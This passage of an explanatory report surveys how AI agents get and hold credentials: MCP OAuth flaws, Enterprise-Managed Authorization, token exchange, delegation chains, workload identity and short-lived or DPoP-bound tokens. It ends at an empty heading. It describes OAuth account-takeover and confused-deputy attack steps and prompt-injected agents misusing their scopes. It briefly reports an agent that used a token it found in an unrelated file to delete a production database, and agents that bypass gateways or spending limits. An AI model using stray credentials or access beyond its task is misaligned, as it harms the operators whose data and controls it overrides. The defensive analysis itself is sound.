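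Under the final July text, authorization servers *should* identify themselves in the reply, but they don't have to. If a server doesn't, and hasn't advertised that it will, the application continues without checking the issuer. The protection is therefore weaker than the release announcement suggests, where the maintainers write that checking the issuer closes the mix-up hole (Model Context Protocol (2026)). They expect to make the issuer's name compulsory in a later revision.

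Dynamic registration still works too. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, so dynamic registration should remain available until at least late July 2027.

Authorization as a whole is optional even in the latest revision, so a server that lets anyone use its tools still complies. Local servers should not use this sign-in and should instead take their credentials from the environment, which is one way agents come to hold static keys.

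Many servers have yet to adopt the July revision. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, probed the same 1,000 entries from the official MCP registry in October and November. In November, 549 revealed their version when they replied, and 400 of these (72.9%) showed support only for older versions. That was down from 79.7% in October, but few servers had visibly upgraded. Of the 422 older servers that the team could compare across both months, 27 had added the new version, 16 of them under a single domain.

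This is only indirect evidence about sign-ins. Another 275 entries required authentication and revealed no version, so the study provides the least information about servers that require authentication. Applications and authorization servers are also responsible for much of the authorization work in the July revision. An MCP server can therefore be out of date while the application checks the issuer correctly, or be up to date while the application does not.

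### A census of 7,973 servers

The most detailed evidence on implementation comes from the May 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from FOFA and Shodan, search engines for machines connected to the internet, and sent each one an MCP greeting. They found the 7,973 live servers mentioned earlier, of which 40.55% required no authentication, 30.45% (2,428) used OAuth and the rest used static credentials. They checked 100 of these servers by hand, and 99 were real MCP servers.

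Most of the open servers in the team's sample were only demonstrations, so the 40.55% is not the share of businesses that have left their data open. The exposed customer database was the exception, and its owner had meant it for internal use. Its records included names, phone numbers and physical addresses.

The percentages also count network addresses, not organisations, so an operator with many copies of a service is counted many times. The team later examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers and removed 387 as redundant, for instance because they were copies of the same service. The search engines also miss servers on private networks.

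*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a later study, found that 91.8% of 414 audited servers lacked OAuth. The nearest equivalent in the larger census is about 70%, which includes servers with static keys because they lack OAuth too. Padilla drew candidates from eleven sources, including code-sharing sites and MCP directories. Many of the servers were probably experiments, since 41.6% of those confirmed in one run had disappeared three days later.

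Hosting companies' defaults can greatly affect whether servers require authentication. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) reports that no server hosted on the Smithery platform allowed access without authentication, compared with 35% of servers hosted elsewhere. Smithery puts an OAuth sign-in in front of every server it hosts, so developers don't have to build one. The comparison includes only seven open servers, but the explanation is convincing.

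### The 325 flaws

To test how well servers implement OAuth, Zhou and colleagues needed to register with them automatically, so they began with the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration, or 46% of the servers that used OAuth. They removed the 387 redundant servers, 32 that turned out to need no authentication, 573 that they couldn't test and seven that replied without involving a user, leaving 119.

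They used a common coding application to sign in to each server, and their software looked for missing checks or tried slightly altered requests. It raised 379 alerts, of which the researchers confirmed 325 by hand. The flaws fall into four groups, and many servers appear in more than one:

| Group | What goes wrong | Servers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic registration | Anyone can register any redirect address, or the server accepts an identifier that nobody registered | 115 (96.6%) |
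| Applications on users' machines | The server lets an application skip or weaken PKCE, or doesn't show the user where the code will go | 102 (85.7%) |
| Ordinary OAuth mistakes | Loose checks on redirect addresses, predictable state values, or codes that work twice | 34 (28.6%) |
| Two-layer sign-ins | One layer lacks a protection that the other has, or the server trusts an address that attackers can alter | 18 (15.1%) |

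(The paper's counts for the nine individual types of flaw add up to 335, ten more than its total.)

These rates don't describe MCP servers in general. The 119 make up about 5% of the OAuth servers in the census, and the team chose them because they support dynamic registration, the feature behind the most common group of flaws. Servers without that feature presumably can't have its most common flaw. The selection may also have excluded some of the best-protected servers, because 316 of the 573 that the team couldn't test had strict company access controls.

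The claim that every server failed rests mostly on one type of flaw. On 114 of the 119 servers, an anonymous caller could register any redirect address. It's debatable whether this is an implementation mistake, because dynamic registration exists so that unknown applications can register their own addresses, and the March 2025 rules recommended it. But it is dangerous, because attackers can register their own redirect address, send someone a link and receive the code if that person approves. Seven of the study's nine CVE identifiers, entries in a public catalogue of security flaws, concern this problem.

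The victim might notice if the consent page showed where the code was going. On 72 servers it didn't.

The researchers also found that 81 servers let an application leave out PKCE or use the plain method. Enforcing PKCE on the server is worthwhile because it is a fairly simple change that would deal with the second most common flaw in their data. They argue that it would remove the most common one, but by their own counts that is unrestricted registration, which PKCE can't fix because the attackers start the sign-in themselves.

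The team stopped before taking over any real user's account and tested complete attacks only in controlled conditions. The study therefore shows how often protections were missing, but not how often anyone has exploited the gaps. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier test that found similar gaps in ordinary OAuth, where 97 of 100 providers left at least one known threat unaddressed.

### When the MCP server is also a client

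An MCP server often needs its own credential for the service behind it. For example, a server for the document service Notion checks tokens from the AI application and is also an OAuth client of Notion. Of the 119 tested servers, 81 (68.1%) had this two-layer arrangement.

The user may therefore complete two linked sign-ins in what looks like one browser visit. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* explains that such servers typically use the same identifier with the service behind them for every AI application. The company says it found flaws in the servers of several well-known organisations that let an attacker take over an account after one click.

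A confused deputy can arise because the service behind the MCP server can't tell the AI applications apart. Suppose the developer has already approved the MCP server at the document service, which recorded her approval in a browser cookie. She later follows a link that starts a sign-in for a different application, which an attacker has registered with the MCP server. The document service finds the cookie and skips its consent page. The MCP server then completes the sign-in and sends its own authorization code to the attacker's application. The attacker can now reach her documents through the MCP server, and she may never have seen a prompt.

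The attack needs all four of the conditions listed in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) guidance: a shared identifier, dynamic registration, remembered consent, and an MCP server that doesn't ask for consent itself. The official remedy is for the MCP server to ask the user to approve each new application before passing her on, showing her the application's name, the permissions it requests and its redirect address. This adds another page to the sign-in, which is probably one reason developers leave it out.

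The rules forbid an MCP server from avoiding the second sign-in by forwarding the application's token to the service behind it. The service might trust a token that the MCP server had not checked, and its logs might not show where the request came from. The application could also use a token that the service accepts to bypass the MCP server and any limits it applies. The MCP server must obtain a separate token for the service and keep it.

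Two of the study's nine flaw types come from the same arrangement as this confused deputy, though none of the nine matches it exactly. Twelve servers used PKCE in their own sign-in but not in the sign-in with the service behind them. Seven servers, possibly including some of those twelve, put the final redirect address in a value that passed through the user's browser and didn't check whether anyone had changed it. On one server for managing databases, this could lead to an account takeover. The researchers recommend keeping the address on the server and sending only a random reference through the browser.

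### What correct OAuth would fix

If every remote server followed the July rules in full, users could connect without sharing passwords or copying static keys into their settings. Each application would have its own grant, which the user could revoke separately. A token stolen from one MCP server would not work on the others. In the two-layer arrangement, the agent would never hold the token for the service behind the server.

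That last improvement changes where a credential is stored but does not eliminate it. An MCP server that keeps Notion tokens for thousands of users is a token store like Drift's, and a better sign-in does not stop a thief from copying the tokens once they are stored.

Broad scopes would also remain, and MCP's method of adding permissions tends to make a token more powerful over time. When a token lacks a permission, the server can reply with the scope it needs. The application should then request that scope along with all those it requested before. If the developer's agent reads a channel on Monday and posts a message on Wednesday, its token may still allow posting on Friday, when its task only requires reading. This saves users from approving the same permissions repeatedly, but the token's permissions then reflect everything the agent has done so far rather than its current task.

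Much of the sign-in's security also depends on the user reading a consent page and noticing an unfamiliar domain or an excessive permission while trying to get on with something else. A company can instead have its identity provider approve connections centrally. A user who approves a connection can't know what the agent will read later, so her approval offers little protection against prompt injection.

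The MCP specification recommends short-lived access tokens but sets no maximum lifetime for refresh tokens. For applications that can't store a secret securely, the authorization server must replace the refresh token each time it is used, which limits how long a stolen copy is useful. But a single approval from the developer could still give the application standing access for years.

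## Can a company decide centrally what an agent may reach, and on whose behalf?

With MCP's ordinary sign-in, employees approve each server themselves on its own consent page. Enterprise-Managed Authorization (EMA), an MCP extension that became stable on 18 June 2026, moves that decision to the company's identity provider, where an administrator approves a server once for chosen groups of employees. When someone in one of those groups signs in to the AI application, the server is already connected.

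### From one sign-in to an access token

Many companies use single sign-on, in which employees reach several services through one account and each service trusts the identity provider to confirm who they are. EMA extends that trust to what an application may do for an employee. The identity provider signs a short statement called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), and the service exchanges it for an ordinary access token. (A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a signed list of facts that another program can check.) *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) defines the format, which is still a draft, although the MCP extension built on it is stable.

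Suppose an employee wants Claude to read her tickets in Atlassian, which makes project-tracking software. Four messages are involved:

| Message | What the recipient checks |
|---|---|
| The employee signs in to Claude through the identity provider | Her password and, if the company requires one, a second factor |
| Claude sends the identity provider proof of that sign-in and requests an ID-JAG for Atlassian | That the proof was meant for Claude, and that the administrator's policy lets Claude act for her at Atlassian with these scopes |
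| Claude sends the ID-JAG to Atlassian's authorization server | That a trusted identity provider signed it for Atlassian, that it names the application presenting it, that it hasn't expired, and that the employee has an account |
| Claude calls Atlassian's MCP server with the access token it received | That the token is valid and covers the request |

The identity provider can grant fewer scopes than Claude requested, and Atlassian can reduce them further or refuse the request. Atlassian says it still applies its own policy and issues its own tokens. Its support was in private beta when it described the system.

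The third message needs the most care. Anthropic gives server operators nine checks to run in a fixed order, starting with the issuer's full address. Some issuer addresses differ only in their last few characters, so a server that compared only the domain could let one customer's users into another customer's workspace. Matching the person is also difficult. Atlassian found that an identity provider might identify the same employee by an email address, an internal code or something else. Email addresses are risky because anyone who runs an identity provider can put any address in an assertion. Anthropic therefore tells operators to rely on an address only if they have verified it themselves or the customer has proved it owns the domain.

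EMA doesn't work with dynamic registration, because the identity provider must already have a record of the application. Dynamic registration is the feature behind the most common flaws Zhou and colleagues found, and a server that keeps it for its other users still has those flaws.

### Who supports it

At launch, Model Context Protocol named Okta as the only identity provider. Claude, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code supported EMA as clients. Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase supported it as servers, and Slack was still working on support.

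Support has grown since then, though unevenly. In November, Okta announced that its products for agents would accept other identity providers that use the same method, including Ping, Descope and Oracle, according to クラウド Watch's *Okta、「Okta for AI Agents」の複数サードパーティ製IdPの標準対応を発表* (2026). Those providers may not work with Claude, and Okta is the only identity provider for which Anthropic's guide gives set-up steps.

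Anthropic is also testing an alternative in which Claude signs the assertion itself, so a company doesn't need single sign-on. But the assertion confirms only that the person belongs to the company's Claude organisation, not which groups she is in. The service also has to trust the maker of the application requesting access instead of a separate identity provider.

Seven servers are few compared with the thousands in the census by Zhou and colleagues. EMA also can't help with servers that require no authentication, because Claude starts the exchange only when a server refuses a request. Companies will need another way to connect to most servers for some time. The ID-JAG draft recommends the method only for applications that can store a secret securely, and directs others to the ordinary consent page.

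The Model Context Protocol recommends a different extension for background services that run without a signed-in user, such as the build bot that posts at midnight. With this extension, the program signs in as itself.

### What remains after central approval

EMA removes one kind of standing credential, the refresh token issued by each service. Parecki and colleagues advise services not to issue one in exchange for an ID-JAG, since the application can ask the identity provider for a new ID-JAG. An application connected to six services this way needs no refresh token from any of them. It may still hold one from the identity provider, which can renew access to all six. That concentrates the risk, but the identity provider can apply the administrator's current policy at each renewal, so a change made in one place affects every service.

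The application or a broker still has to store the access token, and the token's lifetime determines how quickly a dismissed employee's agent loses access. In the draft's examples, the ID-JAG lasts five minutes but the access token lasts 24 hours. Anthropic suggests one hour for the access token, because Claude can renew access without interrupting the user.

A much shorter token lifetime seems practical. Le Fil IA's *Contrôler l'accès des agents IA avec Okta Cross App Access* (2026), a machine-written summary of a guide by Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a test with five-minute access tokens. After an administrator removed a user's right to use the agent, Okta refused new requests within about a second, and the existing tokens expired within five minutes. The extra steps added about 0.6 seconds to a request that took about 30 seconds.

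EMA controls whether an employee's application may connect to a server, and with what scope. InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* points out that EMA doesn't inspect the traffic once the service has issued a token. An agent misled by prompt injection can therefore delete tickets if the scope permits it.

Vendors are adding gateways to cover this. Le Fil IA's *Gouvernez l'accès des agents IA avec Okta Cross App Access* (2026) summarises the second part of the AWS guide, in which a gateway checks every tool call and refuses anything that its policy doesn't explicitly allow. Anthony (2026), in *Agent gateway lets Okta police AI agent runtime actions*, reports that Okta now sells a gateway for the same purpose. An agent can bypass these gateways, like any others, if it can read a usable token. The ID-JAG draft describes how to tie tokens to a private key, but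 makes this optional.

Older credentials are a bigger gap. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes a setting that makes a connector accept connections only through the identity provider. The setting doesn't affect an API key in a developer's .env file, which works without the connector or the identity provider. The Railway token at PocketOS would still have worked if the company had used EMA for everything else.

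### Naming the user and the agent

An ID-JAG always names the employee and the application. One application can run many agents, though, and a service might want to know which of them is calling. OAuth Token Exchange, a standard from 2020, provides for this. The application sends the authorization server a subject token, which shows whose access it wants to use, and an actor token, which shows who will use it. If the server accepts both and its policy allows the combination, it can issue a token like this one (with simplified values):

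```
{
  "iss":   "login.chat.example",
  "sub":   "ana@acme.example",
  "act":   { "sub": "bug-sorter.acme.example" },
  "aud":   "api.chat.example",
  "scope": "channels.read",
  "iat":   1796000000,
  "exp":   1796000300
}
```

The subject claim, "sub", names Ana, whose access the agent is using. The actor claim, "act", names the agent that sorts bug reports. The other claims give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, the permitted action, and the times of issue and expiry, which are 300 seconds apart.

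If the agent used Ana's own token, there would be no "act" line and the scope would probably cover everything Ana can do. The chat service would record each call as hers. If a message disappeared, neither she nor the company could tell from the service's log whether she or the agent had deleted it. When the token names both, the service can log them separately, let Ana delete messages while refusing the agent, or block one agent without signing her out.

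These benefits depend on the service reading the actor claim. A service that checks only "sub" treats the agent as Ana. The claim also doesn't show that Ana asked for a particular action, and it doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen token.

The ID-JAG draft allows an actor claim but leaves the rules for it to later extensions, so two companies could follow the draft and still handle agents differently. The rules will matter because an application might pair a legitimate user's token with an unrelated agent's identity and get a token that overstates what the agent may do. Companies don't have to wait for the extensions, since the access tokens in the AWS guide already name both the user and the agent.

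### When one agent passes work to another

Suppose Ana asks a planning agent for a report on competitors. The planner gives the research to a second agent, which starts a third to run web searches. The easiest way to give them access is to pass them the planner's token. The search agent can then read Ana's documents, although it only needs to search the web. If a malicious web page takes control of it, the attacker can reach everything the planner could. The services can't identify which agent made a call, and the token doesn't record why the search agent has it or what limits the planner meant to set.

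Otsuka and colleagues argue that each transfer should narrow the permitted actions. They find that OAuth handles a single transfer well but that no deployed standard lets a service verify a whole chain of transfers.

Each agent could exchange its token for a narrower one before passing it on. This requires a call to an authorization server at every step, and that server has to recognize the agents. If the agents use services from different companies, they need several such servers. An ID-JAG doesn't avoid the problem, because the draft forbids reusing one at a different authorization server further down the chain.

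Token exchange can keep a record of the original chain, although Prakash (2026) claims in *AIP* that it keeps none. The standard allows an actor claim to contain the previous actor's claim, so a token can list the search agent, the research agent and the planner. But this history is optional, and services are supposed to base their decisions only on the user and the current actor. The list can help an investigator afterwards, but it doesn't limit what the search agent can do.

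### Letting each holder narrow the token

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) lets each agent narrow a token without contacting the server that issued it. The token is a series of signed blocks. The first sets the maximum permissions, and each agent that passes the token on adds a block with its own limits and a reason for the transfer. The paper gives this example:

| Who signs the block | Who receives the permission | Tools allowed | Spending limit |
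|---|---|---|---|
| The root authority | The orchestrator (the planner's role) | All | $5.00 |
| The orchestrator | A research agent | Search and browse | $0.50 |
| The research agent | A temporary agent | Search | $0.10 |

A service checks all the blocks together, and the last agent may do only what every block permits. The temporary agent can therefore search but not browse. If the research agent tried to grant it email access, the token would fail verification, because the orchestrator never gave the research agent that permission. The first block also limits how many times agents can pass the token on.

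The spending limits don't cap total spending, because each applies to only one token and AIP doesn't add up what different agents spend. The research agent could start 20 helpers with ten cents each, a total of $2.00, although its own limit is 50 cents. Prakash leaves tracking the total to the software that runs the agents.

The checks are fast. Verifying a token after five transfers took less than 0.75 milliseconds, and each transfer added 340 to 380 bytes. In ten runs with two agents using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, AIP added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to a task that took about 2.75 seconds, or 0.086%. Speed is unlikely to be the obstacle, even though all the tests ran on one computer and so don't include delays between data centres.

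The security results are less informative. Prakash tried six kinds of attack 100 times each, and AIP rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds but missed tokens that agents had passed on too many times and transfers with no stated reason. Both break rules that AIP itself introduces, so ordinary tokens could not have caught them. Prakash lists a comparison with a real OAuth system as future work.

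AIP also has no working system for revoking tokens, so it relies on lifetimes of less than an hour. It can't stop an agent from misusing a permission it legitimately has. The service being called, or something in front of it, has to run AIP's checks. Until that happens, the temporary agent will still need a token issued by the service, with whatever scope the service offers.

### Authority that appears while the agent is running

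All these methods divide up permissions that already exist when somebody approves them. An agent can also obtain new ones during a task, for example by renting a server or opening an account. In September 2026, Zhu and Wang pointed out in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* that approving a purchase doesn't determine what the agent may do with what it bought.

In the paper's main example, an agent is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated computer with read-only access. It buys one at the right price from an approved seller, and the payment and delivery checks all pass. But the computer comes with an administrator credential and access to outside networks. Price limits don't catch every case. An agent allowed one helper could use four aliases to sign up for four free ones. It could also get a refund for a service and keep a credential that still works.

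Cloud providers already deal with part of this. AWS, for example, treats permission to start a server as separate from permission to attach a particular role to it. Zhu and Wang want a similar rule for anything an agent acquires. In their design, a broker receives the new resource first and keeps its credential from the agent. The broker checks with the provider what the resource can actually do, then activates it only if those capabilities, combined with everything else the agent has, stay within the task's limits. For example, a task might allow an agent to read sensitive data or publish to the internet, but not both. The agent gets a reference that works only through the broker, which checks each use again.

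A reference version of the design accepted all 20 legitimate test sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a separate test with Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, both legitimate cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorised start. The researchers specified these cases in advance, so the results show that the design follows its rules but don't show whether those rules would cover everything a real agent might acquire.

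Zhu and Wang also prove several safety properties, but the proofs assume that every new resource and every protected action goes through the broker. If a provider shows a new API key directly to the agent, the agent can use it without the broker. EMA wouldn't catch this either, because the administrator approved the connection to the provider before the key existed.

### What administrators gain and employees no longer see

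Central approval is clearly better for administrators than hundreds of separate consent decisions. They can see in one place which servers they have approved and for whom, and an employee who changes departments can gain and lose access through the groups the company already maintains. Employees are also less likely to connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. New employees don't have to set up each connection, and Anthropic quotes a customer that connected 2,000 people through Okta with no extra steps for them.

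Employees lose the consent page, which showed them which application wanted access and what it could do. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* calls individual approval ideal for consumer applications because people can control what reaches their data. Employees have some interest in that control too. An administrator who approves access to the chat service may also be exposing an employee's private messages, and the employee might not find out until the agent quotes one.

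How much protection the page gave is debatable. The Agentic AI Foundation warns of "consent fatigue", in which people approve requests without reading them. A careful administrator who reviews a server once will probably do better than 500 employees who each click "allow" in a hurry. But an administrator's mistake affects everyone in the group, rather than mainly what one employee can reach.

Automatic connection can also give agents more access than they need. An employee who had to click through a consent page for each server might connect only the calendar she wanted help with. Under EMA she skips those pages, but her agent may start with access to every server approved for her department, including some she never uses. A prompt injection in a calendar invitation could then reach all of them.

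Central approval is the better default for company data, because the company is responsible for that data and can review a server more thoroughly than most employees would. Companies should still show employees which servers their agents can use and let them switch off those they don't need. It makes sense to ask the employee as well before an agent accesses private messages or takes an action that is hard to undo.

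## How much protection does a short-lived credential give?

Ana's bug-sorting agent could use her access because she had signed in. The build bot posts at midnight with nobody signed in, so it has to prove its own identity to get a token. Traditionally, it does this with a secret stored on the machine, but that secret is another standing credential that a thief or an agent could find.

### How a program proves its identity without a stored secret

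The platform that starts a program has a record of where the program is running and under which account. *Workload Identity Practices* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026) describes how cloud platforms use this information to give the program a signed statement of what it is, called a workload identity. The paper is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. An identity provider elsewhere can then exchange the signed statement for an access token that expires.

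The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is an open standard for workload identities, and SPIRE is its reference software. Prakash lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix among the companies that use SPIFFE. SPIRE has a central server and a small helper program on each machine. (SPIRE's own name for the helper is "agent", but it contains no AI.)

Suppose a company runs the build bot on a machine rented from AWS. An administrator first registers a rule: a program that runs under the account "build-bot", on machines in a certain group, gets the identity spiffe://acme.example/build-bot. The rest is automatic. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the first five steps:

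1. The helper gets a document from AWS that identifies the machine, and sends it to the SPIRE server.
2. The server asks AWS whether the document is genuine. If it is, the server gives the helper an identity of its own and the rules for that machine.
3. The build bot asks the helper for an identity. It sends no password.
4. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and looks up details such as its user account.
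5. If the details match the rule, the helper gives the bot a signed identity document.
6. The bot sends this document to an identity provider that trusts the company's SPIRE server, and gets back an access token for the outside service.

The identity document can be either a signed token or a certificate with a private key. The sample token in Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho's draft lasts 300 seconds and names a single recipient.

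People call this arrangement "passwordless" or "secretless", which means only that nobody had to put a secret on the machine for the bot beforehand. The SPIRE server still has a signing key, and the access token the bot ends up with is often an ordinary bearer token. The company also has to trust the information that AWS and the operating system provide. A thief who controls the operating system could make another program look like the build bot.

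The check is only as reliable as the details it uses. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho warn that if it looks only at the machine's network address, any process on that machine can get the identity. Checking the user account has a similar weakness for coding agents on laptops. The agent and the commands it starts usually run under the developer's own account, so a rule based on the account can't distinguish the agent from the developer's other programs. South adds that SPIFFE depends on knowing and controlling the infrastructure, which a company can't do on a contractor's laptop.

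The workload may also be the weak point. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho require developers to assume that a flaw in the program can expose its credentials even when the platform isolates the program correctly. An agent that runs commands has something like this flaw by design, because a prompt injection might lead it to request an identity it is entitled to have.

### How AWS, Google Cloud and GitHub issue short-lived tokens

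Creating a new token on request is often called minting. The three services differ in what a program has to present and in how far it can limit the result:

| | AWS | Google Cloud | GitHub App |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity | generateAccessToken | Create an installation access token |
| What the program presents | A signed token from an identity provider that AWS recognises | An identity with permission to create tokens for the chosen service account | A statement signed with the app's private key |
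| Lifetime | 15 minutes to 12 hours, depending on the role; 1 hour by default | Up to 1 hour, or 12 if an administrator allows it | 1 hour |
| How to narrow access | A session policy | Scopes, and the roles of the chosen account | A list of repositories and permissions |

In AWS, the program requests a role, which is a set of permissions, and gets temporary credentials for it. A session policy can reduce those permissions but not add to them. If the role allows reading and deleting files, and the session policy allows reading and writing them, the program can only read them.

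Google Cloud's *Create short-lived credentials for a service account* gives a sample request in which the developer can set the token's lifetime, for example to 300 seconds. The request also specifies the "cloud-platform" scope, which covers almost all of Google Cloud. A developer who copies it gets a token that expires soon but can do anything the service account can.

GitHub has a similar default. If a program doesn't list any permissions when it requests a token, the token gets all those the app has. The token expires after one hour automatically, but the program has to specify any limits on which repositories and permissions it covers.

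The GitHub method also relies on a stored secret. According to the instructions for GitHub's own token-minting tool, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, users should store the app's private key in the repository's secrets. A thief who gets that key can create new tokens for as long as the key works, so the one-hour limit reduces the damage only when the token alone is stolen.

Automated release systems can avoid storing such a key when they publish to a service that accepts workload identities. The system that runs the job issues it an identity, which the job exchanges for a token at the destination. The identity records which code branch the job came from. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho recommend that the destination check the branch, because otherwise a job from an unreviewed branch could get the same access as an official release.

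### How many calls can a thief make?

If an agent finishes a two-minute task with a 60-minute token, the token stays valid for another 58 minutes, or 97% of its life, unless the agent's program revokes it. With AWS's 15-minute minimum, 13 minutes would remain.

If a token lasts T seconds and a thief copies it t seconds after its creation, the thief has T − t seconds to use it. At r calls per second, the thief can make r(T − t) calls. The table uses illustrative values of t = 30 seconds and r = 10 calls per second.

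| Credential | Time the thief has | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| 60-second token | 30 seconds | 300 |
| 15-minute token | 14.5 minutes | 8,700 |
| One-hour token | 59.5 minutes | 35,700 |
| Key that the owner revokes 12 days after the theft | 12 days | About 10.4 million |
| Key that works for three years | 3 years | About 946 million |

The 12 days are roughly how long the Drift tokens worked after the thief began using them. Many services limit the rate of calls, which would lower every figure. If a thief is equally likely to copy a token at any moment in its lifetime T, the average time left is T/2, so halving the lifetime halves the average exposure.

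The number of calls is a crude measure of harm, since a few well-chosen calls may be enough to cause it. The main export from Cloudflare took 202 seconds, longer than the combined life of three 60-second tokens but well within that of a 15-minute one. The preceding days of exploration would have outlasted even a 12-hour token. But the Drift thief was inside the vendor's cloud environment and could perhaps have kept collecting new tokens there.

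A short life helps most when a thief takes a while to find a leaked credential, because it may expire first. Most of the working secrets that GitGuardian found in public code in 2022 still worked four years later, whereas one-hour tokens in the same files would have been useless by the end of the day. An attacker's agent that constantly searches new code might still find a one-hour token before it expires.

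### Why a 60-second token can still delete a database

The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so even a 60-second token would have lasted long enough. When an agent misuses its own access, the token's lifetime hardly matters, because the agent's program can request a fresh token just before the harmful call. A token without delete permission would prevent such a deletion regardless of its lifetime.

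A short-lived token would probably have saved PocketOS for a different reason. The agent found its token in an unrelated file, and a token that lasted an hour would very likely have expired by then. Expiry therefore protects against old copies in files, logs and backups, whether a thief or an agent finds them. To protect against misuse of the token that the agent is supposed to have, an operator can narrow its scope.

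### When automatic renewal brings back standing access

GitHub rejects an installation token after an hour. A Haskell library on the package index Hackage avoids the interruption with a background process that keeps renewing the token. Developers have good reason to want this, but automatic renewal, like a refresh token, gives the program standing access again.

The protection depends heavily on what the program needs to renew its credential. If it needs only a stored private key, a thief with a copy of the key can renew from anywhere. With a workload identity, the program has to pass the check on its machine again, so a thief who copied one token loses access when it expires. A thief who stays on the machine may be able to keep getting new tokens. The company can stop the renewals by deleting the program's rule from the SPIRE server.

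To avoid standing access altogether, the company has to tie the token to the task. Its software would request a token when the build starts and stop renewing it when the build ends. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho similarly recommend that a program meant to run for an hour not get a token that lasts two. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs in containers, can tie a token to the container group that uses it and invalidate the token when someone deletes the group. But a service that checks only the token's signature, and not its status with Kubernetes, won't detect this.

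The sample Kubernetes token in their draft shows why it is worth checking the actual expiry date. The token is valid for exactly 365 days, but a separate field marks the time, about an hour after issue, when Kubernetes starts to warn that the program should have picked up a newer one.

### How DPoP makes a copied token useless

A sender-constrained token needs a proof from a private key as well as the token itself. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define a standard way to do this. For a message to a chat service that supports it, the exchange works like this:

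1. The application creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key.
2. It requests an access token and attaches a proof, a short signed statement with the public key, the time, a unique identifier, and the method and address of the request. The authorization server checks the signature and ties the token to a fingerprint of the public key.
3. To post the message, the application signs a second proof. This one names the chat service's address and includes a fingerprint of the access token.
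4. The chat service checks that the proof's key matches the one tied to the token, and that the proof is recent and belongs to this token and this request. It can also reject an identifier it has seen before.
5. For the next message, the application signs a third proof with a new time and identifier. When it renews the access token, it signs another for the authorization server.

A thief who finds only the token in a log can't sign the second proof. An intercepted proof won't work for a different command at another address. The service can also send the application a random value to include in its next proof, which stops a thief with brief access to the key from preparing proofs to use later.

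WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026) says in its subtitle that such tokens make theft "a non-event". That is true only if the service checks the proof and the thief doesn't have the key. A service that ignores the fingerprint and checks only the token's scope and expiry date will accept a stolen token as it would an ordinary bearer token.

The private key also needs better protection than the token. If the application keeps both in the same folder, malware like that in LiteLLM can copy both. A security chip can store the key and sign proofs without revealing it. Malware on the machine may still be able to use the chip to sign proofs, but it can't copy the key for use elsewhere.

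DPoP also doesn't protect against the agent itself. The agent's program signs a proof for each call, including calls that result from prompt injection. The proof doesn't cover the message text, so the service can't use it to tell whether anyone changed "the nightly build failed" in transit.

### Why expiry is easier than revocation

To revoke a token, someone has to know that it has leaked, identify it and tell the service that issued it. Every service that accepts the token then has to find out. A token can expire without any of these steps, because each service can compare the expiry time in the token with its own clock. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho recommend short-lived credentials partly because they reduce the need for a revocation system.

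Revocation can differ even between two tokens from the same company. *All access tokens aren't created equal* (2023) explains that an administrator can revoke a Google user's access token, which typically stops working within seconds. But Infisical's *GCP IAM*, the documentation for a secrets manager, warns that nobody can revoke a Google service account's access token. The administrator has to wait for it to expire, which could take nearly 12 hours if the customer allows the longest lifetime. Removing the account's permissions might help sooner, but it would also stop the legitimate program using the account.

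Companies would ideally have both short expiry times and a way to revoke tokens early. Lombardo, in *Assembly Required*, describes a proposal called Workload Identity Security Events, in which systems notify one another when a program's credentials change or lose their trusted status. A service that received such a notice could cut off a token before it expired. But services would have to subscribe to the notices and act on them, so expiry would remain the fallback for those that don't.

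### What short lifetimes cost

A company that uses short-lived tokens depends on their issuer. Suppose 1,000 agents each use six services and renew every token once per lifetime. The issuer gets fewer than two requests a second with one-hour tokens and 100 with 60-second tokens. Shorter lifetimes also mean that programs lose access sooner when the issuer has an outage. If programs renew halfway through a token's life, they can all keep working through a 30-minute outage with one-hour tokens, but only a 30-second outage with 60-second tokens.

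A break-in at the issuer would be more serious than an outage. A thief with the SPIRE server's signing key could create an identity for any program the company has registered. The server therefore needs strong protection, but protecting one server is still better than protecting thousands of separate keys on developers' machines.

Long tasks can also outlast their tokens. Google's service account tokens come without a refresh token, so a program whose token expires mid-task has to request another. This is harder for the many agents that get their credentials from environment variables. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho point out that these variables don't change after a program starts, so the program may need a restart to receive a new token. They advise against using environment variables for credentials outside test systems.

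The hardest limit is that many services offer only fixed keys. A company can replace such a key more often, but it can't make the service accept a workload identity instead. This is slowly changing. Lombardo, who works at AWS, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake now accept workload identities in place of fixed API keys. If companies widely adopted workload identities, they could eliminate many of the language-model keys that developers now leak.

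### The IETF draft on AI agents

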